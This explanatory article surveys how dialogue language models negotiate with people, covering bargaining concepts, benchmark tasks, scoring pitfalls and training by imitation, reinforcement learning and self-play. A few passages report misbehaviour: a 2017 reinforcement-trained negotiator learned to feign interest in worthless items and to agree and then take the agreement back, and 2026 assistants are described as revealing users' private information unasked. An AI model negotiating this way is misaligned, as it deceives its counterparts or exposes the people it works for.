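# How well dialogue language models negotiate with people

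## What it means to negotiate well, and the tasks used to test it

Negotiation is a conversation in which parties with different interests look for an agreement that each prefers to walking away. People negotiate over salaries, rents, used cars and household chores, most of them without training. Since 2017, researchers have also had dialogue language models negotiate. These are neural networks that read the conversation so far and write the next message. In the tests, the model has its own goal, usually points or money, which the person it negotiates with (its counterpart) cannot see.

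The first negotiating dialogue models were small networks trained on a few thousand recorded chats about dividing books, hats and balls. The latest are general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which can bargain after reading the role instructions for a business-school case. The tasks and scoring methods have changed too, so a score from 2017 and one from 2026 seldom measure the same thing. Comparing them requires a few concepts from negotiation theory.

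### Limits, surplus and waste

Suppose a student is selling a bicycle, and a neighbour has already promised $500 for it. That promise is the student's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which is what the student gets if talks with a new buyer fail. It sets the student's reservation value, the worst deal worth accepting, at $500. If the new buyer could get an equally good bicycle in a shop for $700, the buyer's reservation value is $700. Any price between the two leaves both better off than walking away, and this range is called the bargaining zone. A sale at $650 produces a surplus of $200, the value beyond what the two could get elsewhere. The student gets $150 of it, a surplus share of 75 percent. If the shop cuts its price to $450, the bargaining zone is empty, and two competent negotiators part without a deal.

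The same ideas carry over to contracts with many terms. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark that they built from the cases of MBA negotiation courses, write u_i(deal) for what a deal is worth to party i and b_i for what that party's BATNA is worth. Two more quantities follow:

```
surplus of party i:        s_i(deal) = u_i(deal) − b_i
surplus share of party i:  p_i(deal) = s_i(deal) / (s_1(deal) + s_2(deal))
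```

Party i should accept a deal only if u_i(deal) is at least b_i. Terms that a party would refuse at any price get a utility of minus infinity. Zhu and colleagues set a slightly stricter condition for the bargaining zone, which includes only deals that leave both sides better off. Someone who is indifferent may well walk away to save effort or avoid risk.

The student can use the acceptance rule to decide whether to sign, but not to get $650 instead of $550. In a single-issue negotiation, where price is the only term, each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses, so skill consists in claiming a larger share. A multi-issue negotiation adds a second skill, trading concessions, because the parties rarely care about the same things to the same degree. If a candidate badly wants a signing bonus and the recruiter cares mostly about an early start, each can give way on the term that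 matters less to them. People often miss such trades. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research on a "fixed-pie bias", the assumption that the other side wants exactly the same things as oneself.

### Three books, three hats and a ball

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) prints in full a conversation in which a person and one of the paper's models had to divide three books, three hats and one ball. The person got 2 points for each book and 1 for each hat, the model got 1 for each book and 2 for each hat, and the ball was worth 1 point to either. All the items together were worth 10 points to each of them. Neither could see the other's values, and both would score zero if they failed to agree.

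Each began by asking for all the books and all the hats, which would have given the asker 9 points and the other side 1. The person then insisted on the books and at least one other item, and the model offered one book and the ball. The person proposed taking the three books and leaving everything else, and the model agreed. The person ended with 3 × 2 = 6 points and the model with 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. The table compares this deal with some others they could have reached.

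| Person gets | Model gets | Person's points | Model's points | Sum | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 books | 3 hats, ball | 6 | 7 | 13 | yes |
| 2 books, 1 hat, ball | 1 book, 2 hats | 6 | 5 | 11 | no |
| 1 book, ball | 2 books, 3 hats | 3 | 8 | 11 | no |
| 2 books | 1 book, 3 hats, ball | 4 | 8 | 12 | yes |
| nothing | everything | 0 | 10 | 10 | yes |

The compromise in the second row gives both sides some of everything they asked for, but it wastes points. If the person trades the hat and the ball for the last book, the person still has 6 points and the model's score rises from 5 to 7. A deal is Pareto-optimal when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

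Eight of the 32 ways to divide these seven items pass that test, including the one in the bottom row, where the person leaves with nothing. Pareto optimality is a test for waste, not fairness. It also can't be used to compare prices in the bicycle sale, where every price in the zone passes because any change hurts either the buyer or the seller.

### The tasks

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*, divide the field's datasets the same way, into those where the parties bargain over a fixed amount of value, usually a price, and those where they bargain over several issues that they can trade. Most of the work with people uses a few of these datasets, and their rules differ in ways that affect the results.

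The books and hats come from Deal or No Deal, a task that Lewis and colleagues created. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and collected 5,808 dialogues between pairs of people, based on 2,236 scenarios. Each scenario has five to seven items of three types. The items' values are random, but the whole pile is worth 10 to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both, so the two can never both score 10. The players write freely. When one of them marks the talks as finished, each separately enters the division they believe they agreed on, and if the two entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score zero. The human pairs agreed in 80.1 percent of their dialogues, and 76.9 percent of their deals were Pareto-optimal. In the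 other deals, at least one player could have scored more without the other scoring less.

The conversations are short, averaging 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, and most consist of little except offers, because players have little to discuss about items, such as hats, that matter only for their points. To get richer talk, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) used real goods in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. Pairs of crowdworkers played buyer and seller using 1,402 advertisements for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics from the classified-ads site Craigslist, which produced the 6,682 dialogues of CraigslistBargain. Both players see the advertisement and its listing price. The buyer also gets a private target price, at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 of the listing price. Either player can make a formal offer or quit at any time.

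He and colleagues score the result on a straight line. The buyer's utility is 1 at the target price, the seller's is 1 at the listing price, and both are 0 at the midpoint:

```
midpoint         m = (listing price + target price) / 2
buyer's utility  = (m − final price) / (m − target price)
seller's utility = − buyer's utility
```

In one of the dialogues, a television is listed at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. The midpoint is $233.50, the two settle on $225, and the buyer's utility is about 0.2. The buyer had also asked for delivery as part of that price, but delivery does not affect the score. The value of a dollar also varies with the gap between the list price and the target. On an item listed at $100, one dollar off the price is worth 0.2 to a buyer whose target is $90 and 0.04 to a buyer whose target is $50. Utility is zero at the midpoint, not at a reservation value. The buyer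 has a target but no stated limit, and the seller has no private number, so nobody can compute a true bargaining zone or surplus share for these chats.

CaSiNo, the campsite task of Chawla and colleagues, uses a fixed set of items that people have opinions about. Two players act as campers and divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player is given a random priority order for the three items, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its rank, so a player can score at most 36. Before they talk, the players watch a short tutorial on negotiation and write down reasons for their priorities, such as a long hike or a cold child.

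The 1,030 dialogues average 11.6 messages each, and the messages average 22 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They include small talk, sympathy and pleading. If both players rank the packages the same way, their combined score can be at most 36 points. If their rankings differ, the maximum rises to 39 or 42. Walking away gives each player 5 points, so 5 is an explicit reservation value. Afterwards, both players use a five-point scale to rate how satisfied they are with the outcome and how much they like their opponent.

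The cases in PieArena are closer to professional practice. The parties exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, and each party's utilities and BATNA are private. At the end, they record the agreed terms in a structured form, which a program converts into payoffs. In two of the cases, the parties negotiate only a price. Main Street is about the sale of a small property, and Service Quote is about the removal of storm debris. Hire Talent covers salary, signing bonus, start date, location, remote work, vacation and a special assignment, which is possible with only one of the three start dates.

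In IP License, an inventor and a company disagree about how likely a regulator is to approve a compound, and this disagreement creates room for a deal. If the inventor puts the chance at 60 percent and the company at 20 percent (figures for illustration), a $10 million bonus payable on approval has an expected value of $6 million to the inventor and an expected cost of $2 million to the company. Site Purchase has no bargaining zone, so the right result is to leave without a deal. The buyer wants to redevelop a family's historic residence and keep the plan secret, while the family insists on disclosure and permanent residential use.

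### What the scores leave out

Researchers report the average score in two versions, one over all talks and one over the talks that ended in a deal. Where failure is worth nothing, a simple product links them:

```
average over all talks = agreement rate × average over agreed deals
```

The average score over completed deals and the average over all talks can rank the same negotiators in opposite order. Among the systems of Lewis and colleagues, the hardest bargainer averaged 8.0 points in its deals with people, against 6.2 for the system that only imitated human players. Over all talks, the hard bargainer averaged 4.6 and the imitator 4.7, because people reached a deal with the hard bargainer only 57.2 percent of the time. The average over all talks is the better guide for anyone thinking of using a model to bargain, provided that failing to agree is as bad in practice as the game assumes.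 If walking away is worth b, the failed talks add (1 − agreement rate) × b to the average, so a seller who already has a good offer can fail often without losing much.

The agreement rate is also an unreliable measure of skill, because it rises whenever a negotiator gives in. In tests by He and colleagues, one model playing the buyer of a fitness tracker listed at $60 asked for $52, then accepted $60. That chat counts as a success in the agreement rate but as −1 in utility. In the same experiment, two models trained purely for utility averaged the maximum of 1.00 against people, though only 31 and 22 percent of their chats ended in a deal. That average is possible only if it excludes the failed talks. Utility and agreement rate are therefore of little use separately, and in a case such as Site Purchase, any agreement is a mistake.

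A less obvious defect of surplus share is that ranking by it alone rewards a negotiator for destroying value that would have gone to the other side. In the division of books and hats, the model offered the person one book and the ball, a deal worth 8 points to the model and 3 to the person. Offering two books and no ball would have left the model with the same 8 points and given the person 4. Since walking away is worth zero, the model's surplus share is 73 percent in its own offer and 67 percent in the better one. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report the total surplus as a fraction of the largest total that the case allows. On that scale, 23 pairs of business students in a hiring case averaged 0.874, so about an eighth of the available value went to nobody.

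Points also leave out part of what people want from a negotiation. In CaSiNo, players' points had a correlation of 0.376 with their satisfaction and 0.276 with how much they liked their opponent. These are real effects, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Chawla and colleagues noticed that some players did badly but were content because they found the other camper's reasons convincing. In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, people often took zero points for no deal rather than yield to an opponent that would not move, even though any positive number of points would have been a better score. Under the acceptance rule, this is an error. It is just as plausible that the rule had the wrong utilities, since most people value not giving in to a bully and the game gave no points for it.

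Players in Lewis and colleagues' task also lost no money by turning down a poor offer, because they earned 15 cents per dialogue and a 5-cent bonus only for a maximal score. Refusing an offer in CaSiNo did cost the player money. Chawla and colleagues paid $2 plus 8.33 cents per point, so up to $3 depended on the score, and walking away earned about 42 cents of that. This difference alone may make people look more stubborn in one task than in the other.

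### People, other models and finished transcripts

To measure directly how well a model negotiates with people, a test must have it negotiate with a person. The result depends on who those people are and what they know. Lewis and colleagues told their crowdworkers that they were chatting with another person, and few seemed to notice that they weren't. Zhu and colleagues recruited MBA students at the end of a negotiation course, who should be harder to beat. A sound comparison also needs people who bargain with each other under the same conditions, so He and colleagues randomly paired each worker with either a model or another worker.

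Such experiments are expensive, so they are small. Zhu and colleagues collected 89 completed sessions between students and a model for Main Street and 55 for Hire Talent. Nearly all of the experiments also use role-play. Zhan and colleagues caution that participants who act out assigned parts may not behave as they would in actual business or politics, where they have a personal stake in the outcome.

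Tests between two models avoid the expense of human participants. PieArena includes over 25,000 transcripts of bargaining between models and 167 sessions with human participants. At that scale, experimenters can pair every model with every other in both roles and vary who speaks first, which makes for a reliable ranking. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an open framework for tests of this kind, and used it to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude. It argues for live negotiation as a test because the situation changes with every move, whereas most benchmarks use a fixed set of questions.

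How models rank when they negotiate with each other predicts how they will rank with people only to the extent that people react as models do. In the clearest early comparison, they did not. The hard-bargaining model built by Lewis and colleagues reached a deal in 94.4 percent of its negotiations with a model that imitated human players, but in only 57.2 percent of those with humans. When it repeated the same demand in new words, the imitating model eventually conceded, while people walked away. Tests between models are good evidence of whether a model can do the arithmetic, stay within its own limits and find a trade at all, but weak evidence of anything that depends on human patience, suspicion or goodwill.

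A third approach tests a model with questions about negotiations that people have already held, so it needs no opponent. Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, wrote 35 such tasks for four collections of human dialogues, including Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo. Some tasks are set before the first message (what is the most this player can score?), some in the middle (which item does the other player want most?) and some after the end (who got what, and how satisfied was each player?).

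GPT-4, the best performer overall, averaged 81 percent on the opening questions, which a simple parser could answer perfectly. It averaged 65.3 percent on questions about the finished deal, almost all of which an expert reader would get right. Its estimates of the players' satisfaction correlated with the players' own ratings at only about 0.3. The arithmetic results are now out of date, since Zhu and colleagues measured a computational accuracy of 100 percent for GPT-5.2 in live bargaining. Better arithmetic does not fix the low correlation with players' satisfaction ratings.

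Questions about transcripts can reveal weaknesses that a final score would hide. If a model makes poor deals, they help to show whether it misread the offers, misjudged the other player's priorities, or understood both and chose badly. They cannot show what a person would have done next. Kwon and colleagues also had models write the next message in a recorded chat, and five expert annotators rated a sample of 50 from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 5. For Deal or No Deal, GPT-4's messages scored close to the human originals for coherence (4.47 against 4.5) and somewhat lower for strategy (4.04 against 4.39). The annotators judged whether each message was a sensible move, so their ratings don't show whether a person negotiating with the model would have accepted its offer.

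## Training a model to imitate negotiators and then to seek points

Lewis and colleagues tested four systems in 2017, all built from one small neural network that learned to negotiate by predicting what people had written in recorded negotiations. One system had only this training, one also practised scoring points against a simulated partner, one simulated the rest of the conversation before sending each message, and one did both. Most later training also starts with examples and then improves the model against a simulated counterpart, and it has the same weakness, that the counterpart may not closely resemble a person.

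### Predicting both sides of the conversation

Lewis and colleagues turned each recorded dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side. Each example begins with the player's goal g, six whole numbers that give the count and value of the books, hats and balls. The dialogue x follows, word by word, with markers showing which messages the player wrote and which the player read. The example ends with the outcome o, six numbers that give how many items of each type each side received.

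The network consists of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. One GRU encodes the goal. Another processes the dialogue and computes a probability for every possible next word. It receives the encoded goal at each step, which helps it learn, for example, that players with valuable hats ask for hats. When the dialogue ends, another GRU processes all of it in both directions, and classifiers give probabilities for the six outcome numbers. The system then enters the most probable division in which every item goes to exactly one player.

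Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this loss as small as possible:

```
L(θ) = − Σ log p(next word | earlier words, g)
       − α Σ log p(outcome number | whole dialogue, g)        with α = 0.5
```

The first sum penalises the network for giving a low probability to the word that came next, and the second does the same for the final division. Because the first sum includes the other player's words, the network can also play that player, which both later methods depend on. Nobody had to label offers or strategies by hand.

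### Why an imitator gives way

The network trained only to imitate scored lower than the people it faced, and Lewis and colleagues describe it as too willing to compromise. One reason is that the training loss doesn't take points into account. A message from a player who finished with 3 points counts as much as one from a player who finished with 10, so the network learns what players usually wrote, whether or not it earned many points.

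The wording of acceptances adds to the problem because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make another one. An acceptance therefore often has the highest probability of any single message. Their system also squares the word probabilities and rescales them before picking a word, which favours words that were already likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives "deal" a 40 percent chance as the next word and six possible openings of a counteroffer 10 percent each. After squaring and rescaling, "deal" has a chance of 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73 percent, so the system usually accepts when it would otherwise have countered 60 percent of the time.

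Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* that most of the recorded human dialogues end in a deal, so an imitator sees few refusals and tends to agree however bad the terms are. In one of their examples, the hat was worth 7 points to the imitator, each of the three balls was worth 1 point, and the two books were worth nothing. The other model asked for the hat and all the balls, and the imitator agreed, keeping only the books and scoring zero.

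### Practice against a frozen copy

To make the network seek points, Lewis and colleagues took two copies of the imitator and had them negotiate with each other. One copy, the learner, changed after each conversation, while the other stayed frozen. The learner's updates follow REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, which gives every word that the learner wrote a weight based on the final score:

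```
weight of word t = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)
change in θ ∝ Σ over the learner's words [ weight of word t × ∇ log p(word t | earlier words, g) ]
```

Here r is the learner's score, μ is the running average of its scores, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95. The term ∇ log p is the change in the network that would make the word more probable. If the average is 6 and the learner scores 9, the last word has a weight of +3 and a word ten places earlier has a weight of 0.95¹⁰ × 3, or about 1.8, so the learner becomes more likely to write both again. If the talks fail, the learner scores 0 and the last word has a weight of −6.

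REINFORCE strengthens or weakens all of the model's words, including those that serve only a grammatical purpose, without identifying which ones earned the points. A model can therefore drift away from normal language while its score goes up. This happened when Lewis and colleagues let both copies learn, so they froze the partner. They also made one ordinary imitation update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

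These precautions limited the drift but did not remove it. On unseen human messages, the network's perplexity (roughly, how many equally likely next words it is choosing among) rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after 4,086 simulated conversations. Some of the rise may come from a change of strategy rather than worse English. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) later avoided the problem by using reinforcement learning to change only the part of a model that decides what to say, while keeping the part that puts it into words fixed.

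### Simulating the ending before each message

The other method leaves the weights as they are and spends more computation on each message. The network first writes 10 candidate messages. For each one it simulates five endings of the conversation, writing the words of both players until the talks finish, and then works out the points that each ending would bring:

```
R(u) = average over the endings of [ r(o) × p(o | whole dialogue) ]
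```

In this formula, u is the candidate message, o is the final division that the network predicts, and r(o) is the value of that division in points. The probability p(o) lowers the estimate when the final division is unclear, because conflicting entries score zero. The system sends the candidate with the highest R. Each simulated ending is called a rollout, and the system runs 50 for every message.

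Suppose accepting the current offer is worth 5 points, and a counteroffer leads to 8 points in four of its five rollouts and to no deal in the fifth (again, figures for illustration). The counteroffer's average is 6.4, so the system sends it. But if a real person in that position would walk away half the time, the counteroffer is worth only 4, so accepting would have been better. The system averages the rollouts correctly, but its network underestimates how often the person would walk away.

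### The test with people

Lewis and colleagues tested all four systems in new scenarios, first against the imitator and then against people on Mechanical Turk. Each pair of scores gives the system's points first.

| System | Points against the imitator | Deals with the imitator | Points against people | Deals with people | Points against people, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
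| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

Tougher bargaining seems to have no drawback against the imitator, and the system that combines both methods has the highest score and agreement rate. Against people, it was the only one of the four systems to outscore its counterparts, 4.6 to 4.2, but it earned no more than the imitator had. It came out ahead because the people who faced it averaged 1.6 points less than those who faced the imitator. The two sides together made 8.8 points instead of 10.5.

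The missing points were lost in failed negotiations, when people walked away from repeated demands. During training, the learner had been rewarded for persisting each time the imitator gave in. The combined system's conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitator. The training also led the system to feign interest in worthless items and to begin messages by agreeing, then take the agreement back.

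Rollouts alone gave the best result with people, 5.2 points. A plausible reason is that the candidate messages still came from the imitation model, so the system could choose only among things a person might have written. Reinforcement learning changed the messages, and without rollouts it did worse than plain imitation.

*The Complex Negotiation Dialogue Game* (2017), which appeared within weeks of *Deal or No Deal?*, took that paper's mixed results as a sign that skills learned on simulated users are hard to transfer to real ones, even when the simulated user has learned from human data. Few human players make the same demand five times, so the recordings probably contain few examples of how people react to it for an imitator to copy.

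*Learning Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy with Opposite Agent Awareness* (2020) reports similar results from a second test with people, which covered 1,000 conversations on this task with several systems. The system combining reinforcement learning and rollouts scored 4.5 against 5.2 for people. It averaged 7.8 in completed deals, which implies an agreement rate of about 58 percent, almost exactly the 2017 figure. The paper's own system did better, scoring 5.2 against 5.1, but it also seems to have reached a deal only about 63 percent of the time. Some negotiations failed because people held out for so long that the conversations exceeded the length limit.

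### A practice partner that refuses

If the learner becomes stubborn because its partner always yields, a partner that refuses should teach it to compromise. Chawla, Wu and colleagues tested this idea on the same task with the same kind of network. They stopped every practice conversation after 20 messages and gave both sides zero, so that a standoff had a price. They also tried changing the reward, using a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

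```
reward = own points − a × max(0, other's points − own points)
                    − b × max(0, own points − other's points)
```

With a and b at zero, the learner is selfish. With both at 0.75, it loses three quarters of a point for every point of difference, whichever side is ahead, so an 8 to 4 split in its favor earns a reward of 5 and a 6 to 6 split earns 6. Chawla, Wu and colleagues first trained a selfish and a fair model against the imitator, then trained four more models against those two. They had each of the six negotiate with nearly 100 people.

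| Learner's reward | Practice partner | Model's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator (the 2017 method) | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair model | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish model | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair model | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish model | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

A selfish model that practised against another selfish model ended negotiations without a deal half as often as one trained in the standard way. In one conversation it tried to get the only book, and when the person would not give it up, it proposed taking the ball and two of the three hats instead. That split gave the person the maximum 10 points and the model 7.

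However, the six models' own scores did not differ significantly. The people on the other side clearly gained, averaging 6.18 points against this learner compared with 4.70 against the standard one. For an owner who wants a model to win points, the experiment shows only that a more accommodating negotiator need not earn less. The people also said they liked the fair models better and were more satisfied with the results.

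A model trained with many kinds of partner might do better still, since it could adapt to each one. Chawla and colleagues tried this, but training became unstable once the partner was no longer fixed.

### Self-play with large language models

Large language models can already write, so they are less likely to drift into gibberish and both sides can be trained at once. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had GPT-3.5 play 500 games of Deal or No Deal against itself, kept the transcripts with above-average scores, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. They repeated this for ten rounds.

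The researchers then collected 1,175 conversations between versions of the model and 60 crowdworkers, who earned 20 cents per point and so had a reason to accept a poor deal rather than none. In the original version of the game, the model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. Its agreement rate rose from 6.8 to 96.4 percent in self-play and from 13.3 to 76.5 percent with people. Some of the remaining failures occurred because workers did not always read long messages to the end.

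Nearly all of the gain came from completing more games. Self-play had taught GPT-3.5 to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but not to bargain. Among the games with people that ended in a deal, the model's score did not rise with training (a correlation of −0.04 with the number of rounds), and only 49 percent of the games ended in a Pareto-optimal deal.

A model's self-play score could also stay high while its score with people fell. In one variant, Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on games that GPT-4 had played with itself. Two rounds of self-play raised this model's score with people from 4.2 to 5.8. After a third round, it still scored 5.6 against itself but only 3.6 with people. Each figure comes from a small number of conversations, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

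Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, gave a model advice instead of changing its weights. Two models haggle over a balloon, with the seller opening at $20 and the buyer at $10. A third model, the critic, reads the transcript and gives one player three suggestions, such as stressing the balloon's quality or showing surprise at the price. That player then starts a new game with the old transcripts and the advice in its prompt, while its opponent, always GPT-3.5, starts without them.

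Across 500 games between models, one round of advice raised GPT-3.5's average selling price from $16.26 to $17.03. Suggestions drawn at random from a list the researchers had written did about as well, at $16.83. Over five rounds, the stronger models kept improving their prices but also broke off more and more of the talks, the same trade-off between better terms and fewer agreements seen in 2017. The main experiments of Fu and colleagues had models on both sides, so they don't measure how much sooner a person would have left.

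### Negotiators trained in 2026

The models of 2026 are far larger than the network of 2017, but many of them are also quick to compromise. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to companies training assistants to be helpful and open, which produces models that reveal their users' private information unasked and give way at the first resistance. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including Deal or No Deal, CaSiNo and Craigslist bargaining. As a buyer, the model opened below its own target price in 3 percent of cases before this training and in 78 percent after it. On new scenarios, the trained model matched or beat models of the GPT-5 family.

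This and similar projects use an algorithm derived from REINFORCE, often group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The learner plays the same scenario several times, and GRPO compares each score with the average for that group instead of a running average over all games, so the learner isn't penalized for getting a hard scenario.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a simulated seller that could never go below its cost. The reward was the buyer's share of the surplus, with zero for no deal and −1 for an offer above the buyer's budget. The buyer's opening offers fell during the first dozen training steps. For the next eight or so, they were so low that sellers kept refusing, the agreement rate collapsed, and the buyer often earned nothing. The buyer then raised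 its opening offers, and deals recovered. Later it became aggressive again, this time with an agreement rate of about 90 percent. The 2017 learner never went through such a phase because its partner had no minimum below which it had to refuse.

The trained buyer had an average reward of 0.77, against 0.40 for GPT-5.4 in the same role. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell by nearly half, to 0.41, and its agreement rate fell from 92 to 75 percent. Its reward was still more than twice what GPT-5.4 got as a buyer against the same seller. Some of its skill therefore carried over to a different seller, though both sellers were language models.

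Reinforcement learning can also make a model agree more often and take less of the surplus. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, and then used reinforcement learning to train them against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the models' surplus share and lowered their agreement rate, and reinforcement learning reversed both effects. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the smaller model took 22.4 percent of the surplus before training, 40.8 percent after imitation and 20.4 percent after reinforcement learning.

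Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave zero surplus points both for walking away from a hopeless case and for accepting a deal at a loss. The models gained nothing by leaving, so they learned to make a deal. Lewis and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, in which a model that gave in easily after imitation bargained harder after practice. The method can produce either result, depending on whose negotiations the model copies, how its practice partner reacts and how the reward scores failure.

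*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of a model learning its partner's weaknesses. Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers of four sizes against two of OpenAI's GPT models, then tested them with a newer GPT model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as buyers, neither of which was used in training. Most of the sellers improved. When the smallest was trained with much larger updates, its overall score also rose, by 0.05 on a scale from −0.3 to 1, but it scored 0.175 higher with the GPT buyer than with Claude. For other versions of the same seller, that difference was between 0.03 and 0.08.

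In the talks that failed, this seller kept making counteroffers without conceding anything, much as the 2017 system had. Over half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and nine in ten contained stray fragments of the code it used to record its offers. Because they tested only one buyer from each family, Tabacof and Joglekar cannot tell whether the seller had adapted to GPT models in general or whether this one buyer was easier to exploit. They propose testing on buyers from several families, which would reveal whether a seller had overfitted to one kind of model, but not whether it had adapted to language models rather than to people.

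People have also begun to influence the training as judges. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked 180 crowdworkers which of two negotiations between models was better. They used the answers to build a score that combines the buyer's surplus, how far the seller's price came down, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer had wanted. The score predicted the workers' choices better than profit alone did, and they used it as feedback in prompts and in fine-tuning. Such a score can capture what people admire in a transcript, but the workers had nothing at stake in the deals and could not walk away from them.

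None of these 2026 projects lists a test against people among its results. Zhu and colleagues ran tests with business students that year, but they used general-purpose models, with or without planning aids, rather than models trained by reinforcement learning to bargain. The evidence on how negotiators trained to seek points perform with people therefore still comes from the small networks of 2017 to 2023 and from GPT-3.5.

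## Separating the choice of offer from the wording

Training the 2017 models to score points damaged their English because it rewarded or punished every word they wrote. He et al. (2018) avoided this by dividing the negotiator into three parts. A parser reduces each incoming message to a dialogue act, a short formal summary such as propose(price=150). A manager, the only part the reward changes, picks the next act based on the acts so far, and a generator finds a sentence to express it.

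### One exchange about a television

The television chat from CraigslistBargain took place between two people, but it shows what each part would have to do as the seller. The TV is listed at $275. After some questions about its condition, the buyer writes that 275 is a little high for a 10-year-old TV and asks, "How about 150?"

The parser uses hand-written rules and first finds the prices. None of the three numbers in this message has a dollar sign. The parser counts a bare number as a price if the words next to it also appeared next to prices in the training dialogues and the number is at most one and a half times the listing price. The 10 passes the size test, so only the neighbouring words can rule it out. The parser labels the first message that mentions a price as a proposal, here propose(150). The rules for other acts are looser. "Great, I'll think about it" could count as agreement,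 because it contains "great" and no word of refusal.

The manager is a recurrent network that learned to predict the next act in human dialogues, much as the network of Lewis and colleagues learned to predict the next word. It has fewer than ten types of act to choose from, and it works with prices on a scale where 1 is the player's target and 0 is the player's bottom line. He and colleagues put a seller's bottom line at 70 percent of the listing price, which is $192.50 here:

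```
scaled price = (price − 192.50) / (275 − 192.50)

buyer's proposal of $150:   −0.52
seller's counter of $245:    0.64
```

The human seller countered at $245, so a manager that imitated this seller perfectly would choose counter(0.64). In another version of the system, the network chooses only the type of act, and a rule sets the price halfway between the two sides' current proposals. Here, that price would have been $212.50.

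The generator reuses messages from the training dialogues instead of composing new ones. Each message is stored with a blank in place of any price. The generator retrieves messages that match the chosen act and that replied to the same kind of act as the buyer's. It ranks these by how closely the message before each one resembles what the buyer just wrote, then fills in the price.

The human seller had also offered free delivery to a buyer who lived nearby, but the act counter(245) does not record that offer. When the buyer then asks for $225 with delivery, the parser outputs counter(225). If the manager accepts, it also agrees to the delivery, which was not a factor in its decision.

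### What people made of it

He et al. compared this design with networks that generate replies directly from the words of the dialogue. They trained both kinds to imitate people, then trained copies of each further to increase utility. After each chat, crowdworkers rated their partner from 1 to 5 on showing reasonable human behavior.

The published utilities leave out failed talks. The last two columns of the table include them, scored first at zero and then at −1. Zero is equivalent to a deal at the midpoint price. A score of −1 is equivalent to accepting the other side's ideal price, and it was also the penalty for no deal in training.

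| System | Human-likeness | Agreement rate | Utility, deals only | Utility, no deal = 0 | Utility, no deal = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Words, imitation | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| Acts, imitation | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Acts, imitation with rules | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Words, trained for utility | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
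| Acts, trained for utility | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | 0.22 | −0.56 |

Among the imitators, the act-based systems score higher than the word-based one regardless of how failures are scored. Whether the rule-assisted system scores higher than the two hard bargainers depends on the penalty for failing to reach a deal. The word-based model trained for utility is best if walking away is worth as much as a midpoint deal, but the rule-assisted system scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.31. For the television, that threshold corresponds to a buyer who would pay up to about $246 rather than go without.

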